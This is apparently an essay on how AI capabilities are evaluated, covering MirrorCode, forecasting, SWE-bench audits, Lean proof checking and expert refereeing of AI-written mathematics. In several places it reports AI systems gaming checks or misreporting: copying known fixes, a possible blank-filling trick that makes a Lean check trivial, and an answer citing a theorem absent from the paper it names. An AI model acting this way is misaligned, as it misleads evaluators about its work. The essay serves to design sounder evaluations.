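In software, an existing program can serve as the answer key. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the research organisation METR, models rebuild 25 command-line programs, ranging from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. The models get the documentation, a copy of the original program to run and some example tests, but no internet access. According to Epoch AI, each new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of its hundreds or thousands of tests.

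About a third of the tests are hidden from the model, which prevents it from storing the expected outputs in a table. If all of them were hidden, the model might never discover some obscure behaviour that one of them requires. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* calls a similar benchmark impossible, one that shows the model none of the tests.

Epoch also scores the new program on a separate machine that doesn't have the original, so the model can't pass by calling the original. When Epoch told an agent to get a high score by cheating, the agent failed under the current setup.

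Language models helped generate some of the tests. A model may generate an input, but the original program determines the correct output, so the model's mistakes can leave gaps in what the tests cover but can't introduce errors into the answer key.

The person checking still needs to know whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters. If a program passes 300 hidden tests drawn at random from the inputs its users care about, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such inputs. But passing gives no assurance about a feature the tests leave out. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or secure. And because the outputs must match exactly, a model has to reproduce any bugs in the original that the tests trigger.

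In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one about date annotations. They still count as failures because every test must pass, so the headline scores understate how close some attempts came. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark launched in June 2026, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

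The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, but Epoch can't rule out that it helped.

### Questions that events settle

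Builders can also ask about future events, such as whether a company will release a product by 31 March. Nobody knows the answer yet, so nobody can leak it or record it wrongly in advance. Once the date has passed, a program can score the model's forecast. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

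The checker must write a question that events will settle clearly, but doesn't need to be able to forecast the answer. For example, if the question is whether a company will release a product before a deadline, the wording must make clear whether a release to a few hundred testers counts.

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. Measured by squared error (the Brier score), the better model's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions, and many questions are not independent, since one recession could settle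 dozens of them. The builder also has to wait for the results, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### Tasks built backwards from a known answer

A builder can make a factoring task by choosing two primes and publishing only their product. The builder then knows the answer without having to factor the product. Many coding benchmarks also start from a known solution. SWE-bench takes a problem that the developers of an open-source project have already fixed, gives the model the code from before the fix, and runs tests that came with the fix. A second set of tests checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

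The known fix shows that the task has a solution, but not that other solutions are wrong or that the description contains enough information to find a solution. This hardly matters in factoring, because the product of two primes has only one pair of factors greater than 1. But a software problem can have many good solutions, and the developers wrote their tests for the one they chose. The checker has to understand the problem well enough to tell which details of the known fix are essential.

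OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks in that set that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

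Most of these tests rejected correct solutions by requiring details that weren't in the task description. One task was to build a tool that reads the type annotations in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it gave the function another name. Another task described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed because of the other two.

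OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Of the 138 tasks, 82 were faulty, which makes the overall error rate 16% if nothing is wrong with the other 362 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. But some of those 362 may have tests that are too lenient, and an audit of failures is badly suited to finding them because a model passes such a task whether or not its solution is complete.

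Faulty tests can also reward memory. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks that also come from the history of real projects. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

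| | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4%, it is a share of the whole public benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was more likely to miss lenient tests than strict ones. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in flagged tasks that make up 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

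The scores are further evidence that models can pass many broken tasks. The best models reached 80.3% on the public tasks, or about 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 passes must have come from broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, as could lucky guesses about undocumented details, or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

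The errors in the two benchmarks therefore shift scores in opposite directions, because strict tests lower the true-pass rate and lenient ones raise the false-pass rate. A builder who looks only at the total score can't tell how far the errors cancel out.

### What these tasks leave out

Using only tasks that a program can check leaves out most research and much ordinary work. Epoch AI says that its open problems tend to be concrete and may not require mathematicians' less tangible work, such as building a theory. It also warns that AI may be unusually good at problems that a program can check, in which case progress on the benchmark would be weak evidence of progress in the rest of mathematics. Formal proofs let a program check more kinds of problems, but they still test only whether a model can answer a question that somebody else has chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician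 Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

In software, a precise specification also makes the work easier. Adamczewski told the Epoch AI podcast that models can keep working on MirrorCode for so long partly because they can tell how much of the task they have finished. An engineer whose client is unsure what the program should do can't measure progress this way. Adamczewski also said he would once have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects it is inherently difficult to capture the complexity of real work in any benchmark.

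Greg Burnham replies on the same podcast that builders should choose tasks whose results matter even if they don't generalise. If a model solves an open problem that mathematicians care about, the solution is valuable whatever else the model can or can't do. I see no good counterargument when the problems are as well chosen as Bloom's, since he required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

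The reply is weaker for MirrorCode, because nobody needs a second copy of gotree. MirrorCode is useful for what its results predict about other software with an equally exact specification, and Burnham argues that enough real work fits this description to make those results worth knowing.

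## What a formal proof check does and does not establish

When Lean accepts a proof, an evaluator who can't follow the proof still learns that the theorem is true. But models often also write a proof in ordinary mathematical English, and Lean's check may provide almost no evidence about whether the English proof is sound.

### How Lean checks a proof

Consider the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A Lean version could look like this:

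```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ -1) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg h1 (sq_nonneg (x - 1))]
```

Everything before the first `:=` is the statement. It introduces a real number *x*, assumes that *x* is at least −1 and makes the claim. The proof comes after the `:=`. It first shows that *x* + 1 is not negative, then multiplies *x* + 1 by (*x* − 1)². Neither factor can be negative, and their product equals the polynomial, so the claim follows.

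The commands `linarith` and `nlinarith` search for the missing logical steps. They are complicated and may have bugs, but an ordinary bug in them can't get a false theorem accepted, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step. It rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from Lean's rules. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model found the steps.

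Proofs also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third treats equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same. Anyone can add another axiom, but any theorem that uses it is only as reliable as that axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten proofs. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem and shows whether its proof depends on `sorry`.

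The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, along with code written to mislead the user. Such code could change what the symbols in the theorem mean or tamper with the computer that checks it. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends Comparator. The evaluator writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the model's file in isolation, confirms that it proves the same statement with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms, and checks the proof with the kernel. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the evaluator can add a second kernel, so that a bad proof passes only if both kernels accept it.

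The evaluator still has to trust Lean's logic, Comparator and the isolation. These are the same for every theorem, so thousands of users could notice a fault in them. But each theorem's statement is new, and perhaps only one or two people have read it.

### Statements that mean something else

The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example of a faulty definition. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is correct, but no such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always solve the equation.

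Lean accepts a translation of this passage anyway. The library function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1 and the identity holds. Someone who reads only the theorem will see harmless algebra. To find the fault, they have to read the definition of *n* and know that the function returns 0 for an empty set.

Blanks in the statement are another risk. Comparator lets an evaluator leave a definition blank for the model to fill in. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks for a proof that it is equivalent to a blank, expecting "true" or "false". The model can instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator's documentation therefore advises having a person or another checking program examine every filled blank. The evaluator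 can avoid this trick by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, as FrontierMath Erdős does.

### A false proof becomes a correct one

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not match the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the theorem about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. According to this proof, the polynomial equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and is not negative because neither factor is negative. This factorisation squares the wrong factor, so at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial is 1. The claim about the factors is also false, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

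The model was asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it. The model worked out the right factorisation and returned a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted it, because the theorem is true, but the written proof was still wrong.

In a second example, both proofs were correct. The theorem was that when a symmetric matrix is multiplied by itself, the sum of the result's diagonal entries is never negative. The written proof first changed to coordinates in which the matrix is diagonal. The model skipped this step and showed directly that the sum consists of squares.

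Both results follow from how people usually set the task. The model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing compares the code with the written argument. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. OpenAI followed a similar order for the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People and a model prepared the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument.

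A pass rules out one kind of bad written proof, a proof of a false theorem. For true theorems, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the written proof is sound as models improve, because they can repair more of the unsound ones. Suppose half of the written proofs in a batch are sound, and the model produces a passing Lean proof for 95% of these. If it can repair only 10% of the unsound ones, about 90% of the written proofs that pass are sound. If a stronger model can repair 90% of them, the figure falls to 51%, barely above the 50% that were sound before the check.

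### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found a counterexample, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest and the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. The search took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI released the code with a 166-page paper.

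The official Navier-Stokes problem has four versions. OpenAI claims to have settled C and D, which allow an outside force and ask for a proof that solutions can break down. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls allowing the force a controversial loophole, because the result seems eligible for the prize but many mathematicians care more about flows without a force. Lean can't settle this dispute because it is about which theorem is worth proving.

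An error in the formal statement would be more serious. In January, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed a claimed solution on a Lean forum that relied on an earlier Lean version of the prize problem. Skrivan thought this version was wrong, pointing out that it gave each solution a real number as its end time, which made that time finite. The prize problem is about solutions that last forever. Mathematicians have known for decades that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a formal statement that required only this would express an old result instead of the open problem.

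OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* also claims more than the description of its Lean code does. The paper's main theorem describes a particular flow whose speed becomes unbounded, and concludes that no smooth solution with bounded energy can last forever under the same force. The description of the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives only the conclusion, that for some smooth starting flow and force there is no such solution. That is enough for the prize, but someone who wants to confirm the details of the flow has to look for them in the code.

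Bastounis and colleagues found further differences inside the proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper is about a periodic function *F* of two variables and the function obtained by undoing a derivative of *F* in a fixed direction. According to the paper, bounding the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* is enough to bound the first *m* derivatives of the new function. The corresponding Lean results all use *m* + 5 instead of *m* + 4.

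The Lean proof requires the extra derivative because it adds up waves differently. Any such *F* is a sum of waves, and the more derivatives of *F* are bounded, the faster the waves shrink as their frequency *k* increases. With *m* + 4 derivatives, they shrink at least as fast as 1/*k* to the power *m* + 4. Undoing the derivative can weaken this bound by one power of *k*, and taking *m* new derivatives weakens it by *m* more, which leaves 1/*k*³. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a general result that requires 1/*k*⁴, so it needs a fifth.

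The paper's reasoning holds at this point, but the corresponding code proves only a weaker claim. The final theorem doesn't need the stronger claim, since Lean accepted a proof without it.

The other difference is in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The paper uses it to show that no second, well-behaved solution exists alongside the one that breaks down. Both versions bound the same integral over a region of size *R*. Here *B* measures the difference between the velocities of the two solutions, *A* measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and *C* is a constant:

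| | Upper bound on the integral |
|---|---|
| Paper | *C*/*R* × [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)] |
| Lean | *C* × [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)] |

The last terms of the two bounds agree, but the first terms differ because *A* appears only in the Lean bound. The paper limits *B* in terms of *A*, but removing *A* from the Lean bound would require limiting *A* in terms of *B*. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, as it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

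The two versions also prove their bounds by different methods. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that relate pressure to velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem and covers the rest with another inequality, which introduces *A*. Someone translating the proof by hand might make the same change to save work, but would probably mention it.

Bastounis and colleagues described both concerns to GPT-6 Astra and told it where to look. It found the mismatched lines in just over three minutes each time. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it.

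None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. That would explain the mismatch, but it would also mean that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof is correct.

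Other mathematicians have found the paper hard to assess. Those interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, relaying a Scientific American report, reports that expert readers increasingly think the proof does not follow an approach by two Spanish mathematicians, although people first assumed it did. Several research groups were still working through the paper and the code in mid-October, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026).

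### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always determine whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. They return to the textbook that defines *n* as the smallest number for which an equation has no solution, but now allow any polynomial equation with enough unknowns. If no such *n* exists, they argue, the passage has no faithful translation, so the translator has to determine whether *n* exists. No program can do this for every equation, even with a device that solves the halting problem by determining whether any given program will ever stop.

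More powerful imaginary devices also fail when the definitions are more elaborate. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem on an infinite scale that ranks problems by how many successive limits a program would have to take to reach the answer. The halting problem needs one limit, and for any finite number of limits, some translation problem needs more.

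This has little bearing on ordinary translation. The theorem rules out a program that always gives the right answer, but not one that handles most texts and flags the rest for a person. Similarly, no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Mathematicians also usually have a reason to think a number exists before they define it.

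The argument also sets a high standard for the translator. If a textbook assumes without proof that *n* exists, a translator could write the assumption into the Lean statement or leave a `sorry` where the proof should be, and anyone who read the code would see the gap. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the translation makes a conditional claim where the textbook made an unconditional one. But a visible gap is more useful to an evaluator than a refusal to translate.

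The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. The four-derivative bound was unambiguous, and a translator could have written it in Lean and tried to prove it.

A Meta project provides better evidence that faithful translation is difficult. Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote criticism from Lean users. One looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the only results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were those already in Lean's main library. These complaints concern individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. But the texts were ordinary textbooks, and the project had checked its translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems.

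### What a person has to read

If an evaluation scores only whether a model has proved a theorem, nobody has to read the proof. The length of the proof doesn't matter either. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem itself takes a line or two and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The evaluator should do the following:

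1. Write the statement, or have an expert review it, before any model attempts the task. The reviewer should read every assumption, every "for all" and "there exists", and every definition that the statement uses, down to standard library definitions whose behaviour they know.
2. Test the definitions on easy cases. In a theorem that no solution exists, a definition of "solution" that is too strict makes the theorem trivial. For Navier–Stokes, the reviewer could prove in Lean that a fluid at rest with no force counts as a solution. In a theorem that a solution exists, the danger is a definition that is too loose, as in Skrivan's example.
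3. Run Comparator with both kernels, permit only the three standard axioms, and read anything the model has put into a blank.

Planted errors can show whether the reviewers are good at the first step. The builder could swap a "for all" and a "there exists", or drop a condition. For example, the official Navier–Stokes problem requires the starting flow and the force to die away quickly at large distances. A reviewer should notice if the Lean version leaves this out.

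Newer results need the same checks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He conceded that his own summary of some parts "might make zero sense". An evaluation that scored only the truth of the theorem could ignore that problem, but it would still need confirmation that the Lean statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. When the article appeared, nobody outside his team had reported confirming this.

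If the evaluation scores the written proof, the evaluator also needs to know that its steps are true. One way to check is to require the model to state and prove each intermediate claim separately in Lean. For the polynomial, the model would have to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is impossible because the equation is false. For Lemma 8.6, it would have to prove the bound with four extra derivatives or report that it had failed.

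A person has to compare each Lean statement with the sentence it stands for and check that the proof of the main theorem uses it. OpenAI's code, for example, contains another version of the pressure bound that Lean verified but that the proof apparently doesn't use. Even if every Lean statement matches its sentence, the reasoning that connects the sentences may be wrong, so someone has to read that too. Smaller steps leave less room for unsound reasoning but create more statements to compare.

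The evaluator can test this process by giving it written proofs of true theorems, each with one false step. If the process returns a passing Lean proof without reporting the false step, it can't be used to score written proofs.

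## Having experts referee whole answers

If every step of a written proof can't be put into Lean, an evaluator needs people who can follow the proof to score it. Editors of mathematics journals send papers to specialists, known as referees, who report on whether they are correct and worth publishing. First Proof, a project of research mathematicians, now tests AI systems in the same way, after first trying to do without referees.

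### A round without referees

*First Proof* (2026) presents ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' research. When the organisers posted them in February 2026, they had solutions to all ten but had published none, so no model could have read the answers. The paper warns that a correct answer need not match theirs, because a theorem can have several proofs and a false claim several counterexamples. Somebody would therefore have to read each attempt. Anyone could work on the problems for a week and discuss the results on a message board, but nobody formally graded the attempts.

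OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited feedback from experts and said that at least six attempts, including the one on problem 2, had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the attempts, lowered that number to at least five. Commentary from the organisers and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that its attempt at problem 2 contained an error, which the earlier expert feedback had missed.

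OpenAI's count also isn't a score for the model alone, because staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

The models' confidence did not indicate whether their proofs were correct either. The Sociable reports that when the organisers tried publicly available models, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. According to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, some of the solutions people submitted were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

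### Thirty referees and 39 answers

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems, each with an unpublished solution of at most eight pages, and had another expert check each solution. They ran four AI systems themselves, gave each system 24 hours with no human help, and limited each answer to 12 pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution.

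The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem. They gave the answers animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that referees could compare them without knowing who had built the systems. Two or three referees read each answer at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to make their own judgements. The organisers then acted as editors and combined the reports into a single verdict.

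Referees gave each answer one of four grades. An "essentially flawless" answer had only stylistic faults. An answer that needed minor revisions had poor citations or a few easily corrected errors, and one that needed major revisions had a flaw that would take significant work to repair. Referees rejected an answer if they saw no clear way to save its strategy.

The first two grades counted as passes, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. Some referees were unsure where to draw it. The organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician who knew the field to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the revision was minor. The editors' verdicts were as follows:

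| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 answers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service left it without an answer to problem 6. Momus's developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls, so its score may understate what it can do.

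According to the editors' summaries, nine of the 22 failed answers relied on a citation that did not support what the proof took from it. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a geometry problem quoted essentially the theorem it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. Other answers failed for simpler reasons: two argued for the wrong conclusion, one proved a weaker theorem than the problem asked for, and five were presented as incomplete.

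Referees also flagged missing or wrong citations in more than half of the answers, including many correct ones. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately. It passed here because the organisers had told referees not to grade a comprehensible, correct proof below "minor revisions" because of its writing or citations.

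In the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Although ProofCouncil solved the most, a third of its proofs received negative average marks for exposition.

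### Why fluent writing misleads referees

A well-organised proof with the right terminology used to be some evidence that its author knew the subject, because an outsider would have needed years of study to imitate one. Referees could use this evidence to decide how closely to read. A language model can write in the same style whether or not it can prove the theorem, so the style is now much weaker evidence.

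In the second batch, referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 generally lucid, but it left out the most crucial step and they rejected it. They passed the UCLA system's answer to problem 7, although one of them judged it the most poorly written of the four.

Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the answers had an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail for the hardest parts. A referee who is short of time and checks a few steps at random will mostly check routine ones, find them correct, and start to trust the rest. It is safer to identify the hardest step first, then check it and open every source it cites.

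Even then, the error may be a small part of the answer. In problem 5, on a randomly changing system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a published result as though it held everywhere, when it held only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake.

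A worked solution can mislead a referee, just as it can mislead someone checking an answer key. The grading form in *IMProofBench* (2025), another benchmark of research-level proofs, hides which model wrote an answer until grading is complete, but shows a sample solution beside it. The sample helps a referee who has forgotten part of the subject. But a referee who has read it may also fill a gap in the model's proof without noticing, or distrust an unfamiliar method. Good referees can avoid the second mistake. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 essentially flawless, though it took a different route from the human solution.

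### More manuscripts than referees

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. It grouped them into 372 families of related results.

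A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the faults, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found them, we can learn little from the withdrawals about how closely outsiders had read the papers.

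In First Proof's second batch, 30 experts needed two days to referee 39 answers. At that rate they would need about 37 days for 722 manuscripts, even if no manuscript ran to more than 12 pages and the same 30 people knew every field.

Mathematicians have read some of the 722 papers OpenAI published. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own area, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that one had a Lean verification. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the paper about a problem that had long interested him. According to the retelling in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, he found it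 so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee.

Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other work better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. We can't get an error rate from these opinions, because each reader chose what to read.

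The repository held 719 manuscripts by 20 October. At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, so more than half depended on human readers.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, formed in September after more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI's haste in announcing its Navier–Stokes result. On 29 September the group published guidelines asking AI companies to be more transparent when they release results, including about the model they used. OpenAI consulted the group before its October release. The company published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. The group did not endorse the findings.

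Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, even perfect refereeing of the 719 manuscripts could not show how often the model succeeds. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate either, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI selected what to include. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, in which case the 4,000 would not be a test set in advance.

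### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the problem requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part, in a written proof of 1,147 pages.

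OpenAI gave the proof to a committee instead of publishing it. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), the company asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form and lead the group, and he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Hindustan Times reported that the five wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before they released it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, reports that the mathematicians' advisory group called for immediate release.

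On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. So they checked the statement and relied on Lean for the proof, without refereeing the 1,147 pages.

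Experts also disagree about what the theorem achieves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit, without showing how the limit behaves. He quotes the official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. But Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Both could be right, since a result can be important without meeting the prize's conditions.

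About a month after the announcement, the committee released the written proof, citing the controversy over its secrecy. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the committee's assessments mainly compared the Lean code with the written claims, and he describes the assessments of two related theories as highly incomplete. He is a hostile critic who calls the manuscript slop, but his description of the main assessment agrees with Mint's. So by December the committee had endorsed the formal theorem but not the written proof.

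### Which answers to referee

Referees should read every answer if they can. If they can't, the evaluator should draw a random sample before anyone knows which answers look impressive. Suppose referees read 60 of OpenAI's 719 manuscripts, chosen at random, and find serious errors in six. The estimated rate of serious errors is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. We would learn more about the collection from this estimate than from the opinions of experts who had each picked a favourite topic.

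One mistake can affect several related answers. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew all depended on the same faulty argument, so they are closer to one error than to three. It is better to sample whole groups of related results and to start with the manuscript the others depend on.

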